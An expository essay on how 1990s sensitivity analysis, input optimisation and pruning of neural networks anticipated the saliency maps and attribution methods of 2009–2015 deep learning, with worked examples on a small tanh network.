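# 1990s methods for analysing neural networks and their rediscovery in deep learning, 2009–2015

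## Two periods of neural network research and the operations they share

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. The procedure doesn't produce a written rule, so a researcher can print out every weight of a network that tells dogs from cats and still not know which parts of a picture the output depends on. Methods for finding this out are almost as old as the usual way of training such networks, which became widely known in 1986, and they appeared in two periods. In the early period, from 1986 to the early 2000s, researchers ranked a trained network's inputs by how strongly the output reacted to them, deleted inputs and internal parts to see how much they mattered, and searched for inputs that would produce a chosen output. In the later period, from 2009 to 2015, researchers in deep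 learning (the study of networks with many layers) published very similar methods, mostly without citing the early ones.

A later method repeats an earlier one if both compute the same thing. Most of these methods use the derivative of a network's output with respect to its input, which is a by-product of training.

### Feed-forward networks and backpropagation

In a feed-forward network, numbers travel one way, from the input through layers of units to the output. Unit *j* multiplies each value xᵢ it receives by a weight wⱼᵢ and adds up the results, which gives aⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ, usually with a constant added. It then applies a fixed activation function *h* and sends on the value zⱼ = h(aⱼ). In the early period, *h* was typically an S-shaped curve such as tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends.

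Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) defined them as units whose states are "not specified by the task" in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the *Nature* paper that made backpropagation famous. The training examples specify the inputs and the desired outputs, and the training procedure determines how the hidden units respond to those inputs.

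A small problem shows why hidden units are useful. The output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that connects the inputs directly to the output cannot do this, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) must give the same output although they have nothing in common. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, solved it with a single hidden unit. The unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and a weight of −2 from it to the output then cancels their combined effect.

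For larger problems nobody can pick the weights by hand. Backpropagation supplies the derivatives by which training finds them. For each example it makes a forward pass, which computes every unit's value layer by layer, and then a backward pass. Write E = ½(y − t)² for the error, where *y* is the output and *t* the target. For each unit the backward pass computes δⱼ, the rate at which E changes as the unit's sum aⱼ changes. At an output unit with no curve of its own, δ is simply y − t. At a hidden unit the chain rule gives

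δⱼ = h′(aⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

where *k* runs over the units that *j* feeds, and h′ is the slope of the activation function. The derivative of E with respect to the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* is then δⱼ times the value that travels along that connection. Training moves every weight a little way against its derivative and starts again.

The backward pass can continue to the inputs. At the first hidden layer, training multiplies δⱼ by the input value xᵢ to get the derivative with respect to the weight wⱼᵢ. Multiplying δⱼ by wⱼᵢ instead and summing over the layer's hidden units gives the derivative with respect to xᵢ. If the pass starts from the output *y* rather than from the error, it gives ∂y/∂xᵢ for every *i*. These derivatives, taken with the weights fixed, are the input gradient.

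Researchers in both periods knew that backpropagation could compute a gradient with respect to the input while the weights stayed fixed. Mache (1995) explains in *The Algorithm*, a page of the manual for the Stuttgart neural network simulator SNNS, that error signals reaching the input layer represent a gradient in input space and that the program adjusts no weights. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a starting point for much of the later period's work on images, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) likewise relate their procedure to training, except that they optimise the image and keep the weights fixed. The backward pass starts from an error in the 1995 method and from an object class score in the 2013 method, but the remaining computation is the same. Between the two periods, Bishop derived this computation in full, as the Jacobian matrix, in the *Neural Networks* chapter of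 a standard textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006).

Bishop's chapter also shows why the backward pass matters in practice. The obvious alternative is to nudge each input up and down and observe the output, which takes two forward passes per input. This is practical with ten inputs, but an image network with 150,000 inputs would need 300,000 forward passes to obtain what one backward pass provides.

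### Small networks and large ones

Early-period networks usually had between a few and a few hundred inputs. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues demonstrated a network that detects whether a row of six binary values is symmetrical. It has two hidden units and 17 adjustable numbers, and the paper prints all of them in one diagram. Training took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs. Their other network stored the relationships in two family trees, with 36 inputs, three hidden layers and 100 training facts. Three hidden layers was a lot for the time, and twenty years later Bishop still described the network with one hidden layer as the most commonly used kind.

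The networks of the later period are much larger. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, describe a network that takes in 150,528 numbers (a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels) and passes them through eight layers of weights. It has 650,000 units and 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in five to six days, using two graphics processors. The network is convolutional, which means that in its lower layers each unit receives input from only a small patch of the picture, and units at different positions share their weights. Simonyan and his co-authors trained a similar network on 1.2 million images, and Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used 1.3 million.

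Convolutional networks date from the early period, and by 1996 Bell Labs had a neural network reading handwritten digits on bank cheques. But analysis serves a different purpose in larger networks. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers in the 1990s could often read a network directly, or prune it until it was small enough to read. A network with 60 million weights is too large to read, and the survey attributes the popularity of saliency maps and other visualisations after 2012 largely to their speed and their ability to work at scale.

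Neural networks lost ground between the two periods. Around 2000, much of the machine-learning community preferred kernel methods such as the support vector machine, which classifies a new case by its similarity to selected training examples. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so unlike training a neural network, it cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), who were among those who kept working on neural networks, write that the community had "largely forsaken" them by the late 1990s, and date the revival of deep networks to about 2006. The historian Thomas Haigh, in his 2024 Communications of the ACM column *Between the Booms*, dates the return later and places neural networks at the margin until the 2010s. Both dates make sense, because new training procedures drew specialists back from 2006, and the wider field took notice in 2012,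 when the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

### Four operations on a trained network

Underneath the various names, researchers in both periods did four things to a network once its training was over.

Researchers in both periods differentiated a network's output with respect to its input. In the early period they usually called this sensitivity analysis. Later researchers displayed the magnitudes of the derivatives as an image with one value per pixel, which they called a saliency map.

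Researchers in both periods removed part of a network or its input, by setting an input, a weight or a unit to zero or another neutral value, and measured the change. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network's prediction became "tennis ball". Mueller and colleagues date the first hints of today's research on intervening inside networks to 2017 and 2018. Those dates are fair for experiments that steer a model by forcing units on or off, but much too late for removal. The same survey cites work from 1988 on pruning, which deletes parts of a network and tests whether it can do without them.

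Researchers in both periods optimised the input. They kept the weights fixed and changed the input step by step until the network produced the output they wanted. In *Inversion of multilayer nets*, Linden and Kindermann (1989) aimed for a given target output. Linden (1992), in a Usenet post, traced the idea back to a 1986 paper by Ronald Williams. Simonyan and colleagues aimed for the highest possible score for a class such as "goose" or "ostrich".

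Researchers in both periods also displayed hidden units to see what each had learned to respond to. The family-tree paper of 1986 draws the weights into six hidden units as black and white rectangles. From these, a reader can tell that one unit separates the English family from the Italian one and another encodes a person's generation. Zeiler and Fergus found the nine places in a set of images that activated a unit most and projected the unit's activity back into the image. They could not draw the weights in their upper layers as the 1986 paper did, because those weights do not connect to pixels.

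### One network, three answers

A network with two inputs is enough to show that these operations can disagree. Let

y = tanh(3x₁) + 0.5x₂

Here x₁ reaches the output through one hidden unit, with a weight of 3, and x₂ connects to the output directly. For the input (2, 1), the hidden unit receives 6, and tanh(6) is 0.99999, so *y* is about 1.50. Of this, x₁ contributes 1.00 and x₂ contributes 0.50.

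The input gradient for x₁ is the slope of tanh multiplied by the weight of 3. The slope is 1 − tanh², which is about 0.000025 at 6, so the derivative is about 0.00007. The derivative for x₂ is 0.5, so by this measure x₂ matters almost 7,000 times as much as x₁.

Removing the inputs one at a time, by setting each to zero, lowers *y* by 1.00 for x₁ and by 0.50 for x₂. By this measure, x₁ matters twice as much as x₂.

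The reason is the shape of tanh. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 1 reduces *y* by only 0.005, while lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduces *y* by another 0.09, and from 0.5 to 0 by another 0.91. At x₁ = 2 the hidden unit is saturated, meaning that it is in the flat part of its curve, where a small change in input barely affects the output. The gradient through a saturated unit is close to zero even though the unit may be contributing as much as it can.

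Multiplying the gradient by the input value gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing that input. The estimate extends the slope at the current point in a straight line back to zero. For x₂, whose effect is a straight line, it gives 0.5, which is correct. For x₁ it gives 0.00015, but the true figure is 1.00. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) identify a class of networks in which these products add up exactly to the output: those built from straight-line pieces with no constant terms. The network in this example uses tanh, which is not made of straight-line pieces, and the products add up to 0.50 when the output is 1.50.

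Optimising the input requires a limit on its size, because *y* grows without bound as x₂ grows. Simonyan and colleagues subtract a penalty for large pixel values for much the same purpose. Among inputs of the same length as (2, 1), which is √5, *y* is highest at about (0.71, 2.12), where it is about 2.03. Reducing x₁ from 2 to 0.71 lowers *y* by only 0.03 and allows x₂ to increase from 1 to 2.12, which raises *y* by 0.56.

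| Operation | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient at (2, 1) | 0.00007 | 0.5 |
| Fall in *y* when the input is set to zero | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.00015 | 0.5 |
| Best input of length √5 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

Every row is calculated correctly, but the methods measure different things. The gradient measures how *y* would respond to a slight change from the current input. Montavon and colleagues explain that, for a network that detects cars, sensitivity analysis shows what would make an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car. Removal comes closer to showing the latter, but its result depends on what replaces the missing value. Replacing x₁ with 1 instead of 0 reduces the fall in *y* from 1.00 to 0.005. The optimised input has little to do with (2, 1), because it shows what activates this network most strongly within a limit that the researcher chose.

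The gradient also depends on the input. At (0, 1) the derivative for x₁ is 3, six times that for x₂, so the ranking of the two variables reverses although the network is unchanged. Bishop notes that the derivatives hold only for small changes and must be recomputed for each new input.

Networks without tanh units can still saturate. Krizhevsky and his co-authors replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which they call non-saturating because it keeps rising as its input grows. But it is flat below zero, so a unit that is switched off passes no gradient, even where a larger change of input would switch it on. The last step of an image classifier, which turns class scores into probabilities, also has nearly flat regions. The slope of a probability *p* with respect to its own class score is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. Simonyan and his co-authors used the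 class scores instead of the probabilities because an optimiser can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. Their choice also avoids the small gradients of the last step.

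## Input gradients: sensitivity analysis in the 1990s and saliency maps in 2013

In the early period, researchers often computed input gradients to find out which inputs a network could do without. Steppe (1994), in *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, a dissertation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, gives several reasons to remove inputs. Each input costs money to measure, adds weights to train and raises the number of examples needed for training. Irrelevant inputs can also make predictions worse, because training fits the network too closely to the limited data available.

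An input gradient, however, describes the network at only one data point. Deciding which input variables to remove permanently requires a global ranking, with one importance score per variable for the whole data set. The early measures combine the gradients from many data points into that score in different ways.

### Ranking inputs over a whole data set

Ruck, Rogers and Kabrisky published an early measure in *Feature Selection Using a Multilayer Perceptron* (1990). They called it saliency, and they meant the size of the input gradient, as researchers did again in 2013, and not the rise in error that the word stands for in pruning. In Steppe's notation, slightly simplified, the saliency of input *i* is

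Λᵢ = Σₚ Σₘ Σᵣ Σₖ |∂yₖ/∂xᵢ|

Here *k* runs over the network's outputs, and the other three sums run over the points where one computes the derivative. For each training example *p*, Ruck's procedure varies one input *m* over *R* evenly spaced values across its range, holding the other inputs fixed, then repeats this for the next input. The extra points are meant to cover more of the input space than the data do. With ten inputs and ten values each, this scheme uses 100 points per training example, whereas a full grid would have ten billion points. The absolute value stops positive and negative derivatives from cancelling.

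Steppe preferred to average over only the training examples, which in this case takes a hundredth of the computation. Guo and Uhrig had already done something similar for a nuclear power plant. To learn which measurements affected efficiency most, they averaged the absolute derivatives of a network that predicted the plant's heat rate. They then trained a second network to predict the most influential measurement from the others.

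To compare ways of averaging, Steppe trained networks on two inputs, one informative and one pure noise. When the two classes did not overlap, the informative input was about nine times as salient as the noise, whether Steppe averaged over the data, random points, Ruck's points or the whole space. The four methods had to give the same ratio because these networks had a single hidden unit. The derivatives for both inputs contain the same slope, which cancels in their ratio and leaves only the ratio of two weights. In a network with several hidden units, the four ratios can differ.

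Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reported to the US Office of Naval Research on networks that predict measurements of gallium arsenide chips from one manufacturing stage to the next. The report includes a conference paper, written with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete, on removing inputs from such networks. For a network with one hidden layer they write the derivative of output *k* with respect to input *i* as

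Sₖᵢ = oₖ′ Σⱼ wₖⱼ yⱼ′ vⱼᵢ

where vⱼᵢ is the weight from input *i* to hidden unit *j*, wₖⱼ is the weight from there to the output, and oₖ′ and yⱼ′ are the slopes of the two units' activation functions. This is the backward pass to the inputs, written out for a small network. Zurada and his co-authors point out that every training example yields its own set of values S(n), because the slopes change from example to example although the weights do not. They offer three ways to combine the *N* sets:

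- the root mean square, √(Σₙ Sₖᵢ(n)² / N)
- the mean absolute value, Σₙ |Sₖᵢ(n)| / N
- the maximum, maxₙ |Sₖᵢ(n)|

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of the inputs. Take the network y = tanh(3x₁) + 0.5x₂ from the previous section and ten examples, nine at (2, 1) and one at (0, 1). The derivative for x₂ is 0.5 everywhere, so x₂ scores 0.5 by all three measures. The derivative for x₁ is practically zero in the first nine examples and 3 in the last. Its mean absolute value is 0.3, which puts x₁ behind x₂, but its root mean square is 0.95 and its maximum is 3, which both put x₁ well ahead. Zurada saw a use for the maximum in such cases because it gives a high score to an input that matters in only a few examples. With the maximum, however, a few noisy examples can make a useless input look important.

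An input's significance Φᵢ is then its largest sensitivity over all the outputs. Significances can be compared only if the inputs have the same range, because an income in dollars has a derivative a thousand times smaller than the same income in thousands of dollars. To decide which inputs to drop, Zurada and his co-authors sort them from most to least significant and divide each significance by the next one down. If the largest ratio is more than twice every other ratio, they drop all the inputs below that gap and retrain the network.

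Their first experiment used 81 generated examples with four inputs, the fourth of which was known to have no effect on either output. The measure correctly identified the fourth input as irrelevant, and the network learned the task in fewer training cycles without it. When they deleted a necessary input instead, the error stuck at about 0.25, well above the target of 0.001. A harder experiment used 500 noisy examples with 20 inputs, seven of which influenced the outputs, two only weakly. The measure ranked both weak inputs below some that had no connection with the outputs. The researchers considered this acceptable given how much error they had allowed in training, but it shows that an input with a low rank could still be relevant.

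Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada (1995), in *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis*, used nearly the same measure. Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, a thesis at the University of Stellenbosch, gives it as

Φᵢ = maxₖ √(Σₙ Sₖᵢ(n)² / N)

which is Zurada's root mean square followed by the maximum over outputs. What changed was the cut. Engelbrecht and his co-authors dropped everything below the point where significance falls by more than a chosen factor from one input to the next. The older rule has an awkward flaw, which Engelbrecht explains with a network of two inputs, one of them useless. There is only one gap, so there is no other gap to compare it with, and the useless input stays. The newer rule has its own weakness, since the right factor differs from problem to problem.

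Engelbrecht also tested an assumption that users of input gradients often make, that a network which has learned a function has also learned its slope. After training on sin(2π(1 − z²)), the networks' outputs correlated with the true function at 0.99, and their derivatives correlated with the true derivative at 0.94. The somewhat lower correlation for derivatives matters to anyone who uses input gradients to draw conclusions about the chip, the reactor or the patient, and less to someone who only wants to know how the network behaves.

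By 1997 there were enough such measures for Steppe and Bauer to publish a survey, *Feature Saliency Measures*. They divide the measures into two families, one based on derivatives and the other on the size of the weights leaving each input, and derive formulas that connect the two. The later section on tests against known answers covers how well the measures rank inputs.

### A credit application in a programmers' magazine

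A global ranking can't tell a loan applicant why a bank's network turned down their application. *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 article by Klimasauskas in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, addresses this problem. It starts from the complaint that an expert system can list the rules behind a conclusion, while a neural network has only numbers. Klimasauskas proposes taking the case at hand, adding a small amount to one input, running the network, subtracting the same amount, and running it again. The difference in output is then divided by the total change in input. Repeating this for every input gives an estimate of the input gradient for that case.

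His illustration is an imaginary network that scores credit applications and rejects anything below 0.5. One applicant gets 0.3.

| Change to the application | New output | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 10% | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Income down 10% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Expenses up 10% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Expenses down 10% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Owns instead of rents | 0.31 | +0.01 |

Klimasauskas looks for the input that would have to change least to turn the rejection into an acceptance. This is income, so he gives low income as the main reason for the rejection and high expenses as a secondary one. Home ownership hardly matters for this applicant, though he adds that it might matter most for another. In his invented figures, a rise in income helps the applicant twice as much as an equal fall hurts, a difference that a derivative would not show. His program averages the two effects, but he suggests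 reporting them separately.

The article came with a working program in C, for a network with three inputs, five hidden units and two outputs. Training took three hours on a Toshiba 5200. Klimasauskas then mapped the derivatives over the whole range of inputs and found them large only near the borders between classes. For example, the output was most sensitive to input 1 when that input lay between 0.45 and 0.55 and input 2 lay above 0.7.

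He rightly concludes from this that an input may still be important even if small changes to it have no effect, because the same changes might have a large effect when the other inputs have different values. If no input produces a noticeable difference, he proposes increasing the step size until one does. He also uses the required step size as a rough gauge of confidence, reasoning that a decision that a tiny change can overturn is less certain than one that withstands a large change.

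The article evaluates its method only on a toy data set, and its credit network is hypothetical. But it explains an individual decision, states that the explanation holds only for that case, and warns about flat regions and offers a remedy. Steppe's 1994 dissertation cites the article and summarises its method, so at least some academic researchers had read it.

### The gradient as an explanation, 2009

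Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, which appeared in a journal the following year, put the idea on a formal footing. If p(x) is the probability that a classifier assigns to the positive class, the explanation for a case x₀ is the gradient of that probability:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

The sign of each entry shows whether a slight increase in that input would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. They call this a local explanation, which can differ from case to case and does not depend on whether the classifier is right.

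A simple drawing in the paper shows the difference from a global ranking. The positive examples fill a right-angled triangle in a plane. Over the whole data set, the two coordinates matter equally. But near the vertical edge only a horizontal move changes the class, near the horizontal edge only a vertical move does, and along the slanted edge both coordinates matter.

Baehrens and his co-authors wanted a method that would work for any classifier, including those that give no probabilities. When a classifier gave none, they trained a smooth classifier, which weighs nearby examples by distance, to imitate its decisions, and then differentiated the imitation. They applied this to a support vector machine that separates handwritten twos from eights in 16-by-16-pixel images. The imitation disagreed with the original on 2% of the test digits. They displayed each gradient as an image, with positive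 values in white and negative values in black, in which one can see the strokes that would turn a two into an eight. None of their experiments used a neural network.

Baehrens and colleagues took their main test from drug development, where chemists need to avoid compounds that cause mutations in DNA. They described 6,512 compounds by counting 142 kinds of molecular fragment in each. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that outputs probabilities, on 2,000 of the compounds and computed a gradient for each of the other 4,512. Chemists already knew that ten of the fragments were toxic and that five counteracted toxicity. When the researchers ranked all 142 fragments by average gradient, nine of the ten toxic fragments came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth came 81st, apparently because very few compounds contained it. The five that counteract toxicity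 had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would have had if they had filled the bottom five places.

This is good evidence that the gradients carry chemical information. It is weaker evidence that they explain individual predictions, because averaging over 4,512 compounds produces a global ranking like those of the 1990s, except that the average keeps its sign. The test on steroids does depend on single cases. Epoxides are fragments that usually make a compound mutagenic, and their gradients were positive in almost all the non-steroid compounds that contained them. In steroids, their gradients were just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids. The classifier had learned this exception from the data alone, and a ranking over all compounds would have hidden it.

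### Had neural network researchers explained only whole data sets?

Baehrens and his co-authors contrast their work with the neural network literature, which they write had taken "solely an ensemble view", meaning that it measured importance over all the data together. They give input pruning as the example. In their abstract they go further and call decision trees the only method then able to explain single predictions.

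The statement is fair about input pruning but wrong about the neural network literature as a whole. Ruck, Zurada and Engelbrecht all averaged or took maxima over many points, because they wanted to drop inputs altogether. But Klimasauskas had explained one applicant's rejection eighteen years earlier, using the same quantity estimated by small steps. Zurada's procedure also computes the sensitivities S(n) for each example before averaging them, so stopping before the averaging would have given a local explanation in 1994 with no new computation.

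The related-work section of the 2009 paper contains further exceptions. Féraud and Clérot (2002) measured the importance of a neural network's inputs for clusters of similar cases, and Lemaire and Féraud (2007) did so case by case. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) explained individual predictions of several kinds of model, including neural networks, by leaving out inputs. Suermondt (1992) had done much the same for Bayesian belief networks, which are not neural networks and compute probabilities from explicit links between variables. These researchers changed inputs by larger amounts or omitted them, whereas Baehrens and his co-authors rightly note that their gradient handles continuous inputs directly and gives a direction in which several inputs change together. These differences support a claim to a general and well-defined gradient method for all classifiers, but not the claim in the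 abstract.

In his thesis, Engelbrecht also used the derivatives at each training example to find the examples closest to a border between classes, and trained the network on those. Early researchers used gradients for individual cases for several purposes, but rarely to explain a case to a person.

### From a vector to a picture of a photograph

Simonyan and colleagues reached the same derivative from the direction of image recognition. Their argument starts with a model so simple that one can read its weights. Suppose the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels of an image *I*:

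S(I) = wᵀI + b

The size of each weight then tells how much the score reacts to that pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to a given image I₀ the first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

So the input gradient plays the part of the weights for images very similar to I₀. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and therefore three derivatives. To get one number per pixel they take the largest in absolute value:

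Mᵢⱼ = max over colours *c* of |w(i, j, c)|

The saliency map is the array *M* shown as an image. Each published map is the average of ten maps computed from cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

Even in a linear model, a pixel with a large weight and a value of zero contributes nothing to the score, so the weight shows only what would happen if the pixel changed. Simonyan and his co-authors acknowledge this in their second interpretation of the map, which is that it marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Klimasauskas applied the same criterion to the loan application. Simonyan and his co-authors then suppose that these pixels will lie on the object, which is a reasonable guess about photographs but doesn't follow from the mathematics. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, which Baehrens and his co-authors had kept, so a pixel that would raise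 the "dog" score if it were lighter can look as bright on the map as one that would lower it.

Simonyan and his co-authors tested the guess in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where a program had five attempts to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. The winner trained on images with such boxes, but Simonyan and his co-authors used only class names. They sampled the object's colours from the 5% of pixels where the saliency map was brightest, and the background's colours from the 30% where it was darkest. A standard segmentation program then used these samples to separate the object from the background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own entry the year before, which had trained on boxes.

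The 46.4% error rate includes images for which the network named the wrong class, which is not a fault of the maps. The network missed the right class in all five attempts on 17.7% of validation images. If it did about as well in the contest, it drew a wrong box for roughly a third of the objects it named correctly. The correct boxes are also partly due to the segmentation program, which the researchers added because a saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a head, and colour helps to recover the rest. The result therefore shows that the brightest pixels tend to lie on the object, but it is not evidence that the map outlines the object or ranks its parts correctly.

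The 2013 work was new mostly in its setting. Simonyan and his co-authors computed the gradient for photographs, through eight layers of weights and for any of 1,000 classes, and obtained useful object locations from a network trained without location labels. Both the derivative and its application to a single case were old. Simonyan and his co-authors credit Baehrens and his co-authors with "a similar technique" and cite nothing on sensitivity analysis from the 1990s. They were also not the first to show gradients as a picture. The 2009 paper did this for digits, and a group working on brain scans had proposed a map of voxel saliency in 1995.

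Simonyan and his co-authors also compared backpropagation, layer by layer, with the deconvolutional network that Zeiler and Fergus had used to project a unit's activity back to the image. They found that the two are the same except at rectified linear units. There, backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit was off during the forward pass, while the deconvolutional network blocks it if the signal coming back is negative.

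### Flat regions, from 1991 to 2017

In the example network, x₁ accounts for most of the output at (2, 1), but saturation leaves the derivative of the output with respect to x₁ close to zero. Researchers ran into this problem repeatedly. Klimasauskas described it in 1991 and proposed changing the inputs in larger steps.

Steppe found the same effect in 1994 while working on global rankings. When two classes lie far apart, a network switches from one output to the other somewhere between them, so the derivatives peak where there are no data and are small at the actual examples. An average over the data alone misses this peak, while Ruck's additional points capture some of it. Steppe considered the consequences for averages, but not what to tell someone about a single example where the derivatives are small.

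Baehrens and his co-authors spend a page on what to do when the derivative is zero. Their example has three clusters in a row, with the middle one belonging to a different class. At the centre of the middle cluster the probability is at its maximum, so the gradient vanishes, although moving far enough left or right would change the class. They suggest looking at the second derivatives, which measure curvature. Here the curvature is strongest in the horizontal direction, which identifies the relevant input but not which way to move. They admit that this also fails on a true plateau. In the tanh example, the second derivative for x₁ at (2, 1) is about −0.0004, hardly more useful than the first. Their practical advice is to make the stand-in classifier smoother, so that its slope reflects borders farther away. This has the same purpose as Klimasauskas's larger step, though they do not cite him.

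Simonyan and his co-authors do not discuss vanishing gradients at all, although their use of class scores avoids one cause of them.

Two remedies from the following years do not use the local slope. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output value and distribute it backwards through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units below in proportion to what each contributed to its sum, so the total stays the same, apart from what goes to constant terms. Because the slope of the activation function is not used, the saturated unit in the example, which contributes 1.00 to the output, passes all of it to x₁, and x₂ receives 0.50. Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote both this paper and the 2009 one.

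Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, kept the gradient but stopped relying on a single point. They choose a baseline x′, for instance a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This is the method of integrated gradients. The line starts outside the flat region and crosses the steep part of the curve. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the example gives tanh(6) = 1.00 for x₁ and 0.50 for x₂, which add up to the whole output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The method's weakness is that the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. With (1, 0), which is already in the flat region, x₁ receives only 0.005.

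Sundararajan and his co-authors justify integrated gradients with a one-input network of the same kind, 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though the input caused the whole rise. Klimasauskas had made the same observation in 1991, but the field had to rediscover it. His solution was to enlarge the step until the output changed, with no fixed starting point and no guarantee that the effects of several inputs would add up. Integrated gradients provide both, which made them an advance on his method.

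### Sensitivity analysis after the saliency map

Sensitivity analysis continued as a separate line of work alongside saliency maps, largely with small networks and tables of measurements, and still aimed to rank inputs over a data set. Parkins and Nandi (2005), in *Method for calculating first-order derivative based feature saliency information*, used the derivatives of a trained network to select inputs for recognising handwritten digits and compared the result with that of a genetic algorithm. Kowalski and Kusy (2018), in *Determining significance of input neurons for probabilistic neural network*, applied the procedure to probabilistic neural networks five years after the first ImageNet saliency maps.

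Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022) published *NeuralSens*, a package for the statistical language R. It computes the derivatives of a trained network at every example and reports their mean, standard deviation and mean square for each input. The standard deviation, which Zurada's averages lack, measures how much an input's effect varies between examples. In the ten-example case above, the derivatives for x₂ have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of zero, a sign that the output depends linearly on x₂. For x₁ the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so its effect varies greatly.

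A year later Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, replaced the single figure per input with a curve. For each input they compute

(Σₙ |Sᵢ(n)|^α / N)^(1/α)

and let α grow from 1 upwards. At α = 1 this is the mean absolute value, at α = 2 it is the root mean square, and as α increases without limit it approaches the maximum, so the three averages of 1994 are points on one curve. In the ten-example case the curve for x₂ stays at 0.5 while the curve for x₁ climbs from 0.3 towards 3. They cross at an α of about 1.3, which is where the ranking of the two inputs reverses.

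## Pruning: estimating what a weight or unit is worth by its removal

Early-period researchers cut weights and hidden units out of trained networks for much the same reasons as they dropped inputs, mainly to prevent overfitting. But a network with too few weights can't represent the task. Since nobody could work out the right size in advance, researchers usually trained a network that was too large and then pruned it. *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation*, a 1991 conference paper, lists better generalisation and savings in memory and computing time as benefits of pruning.

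Some researchers also pruned networks to understand them. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) complained that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo". They wanted to reduce the network to a skeleton whose behaviour a few rules could describe. For this purpose, they thought a simple network that is right in 95% of cases could be preferable to a complex one that is always right.

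### Skeletonization

An easy way to judge a hidden unit is by the size of its outgoing weights, but Mozer and Smolensky give several reasons why this misleads. The effects of large weights may cancel out. The units that receive them may be saturated, or may have only small outgoing weights themselves. Or the unit's activity may hardly vary, in which case a constant could replace it. They therefore define the relevance of unit *i* by what happens when it is gone:

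ρᵢ = E(without unit *i*) − E(with unit *i*)

where E is the error over the training set. Measuring this directly takes a pass through all the training examples for every unit, so a network with 100 units and 1,000 examples needs 100,000 forward passes. To avoid this, they give each unit a gating coefficient αᵢ, which multiplies the signal that the unit sends on:

oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the activity of unit *i* and *f* is the activation function. With αᵢ = 1 the unit works normally, and with αᵢ = 0 it has no influence, so the relevance is E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1). The derivative of E at αᵢ = 1 gives the rate at which the error changes as one starts to turn the unit down. If the error kept changing at that rate all the way to zero, the relevance would be

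ρ̂ᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ at αᵢ = 1

Backpropagation computes this derivative for all units at once. The coefficients are only notation and always equal 1. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂αᵢ equals oᵢ · ∂E/∂oᵢ, the unit's activity times the gradient of the error with respect to that activity. This is gradient times input, applied to the error and to any unit in the network, and it can be just as wrong as it was for the saturated unit in the two-input example.

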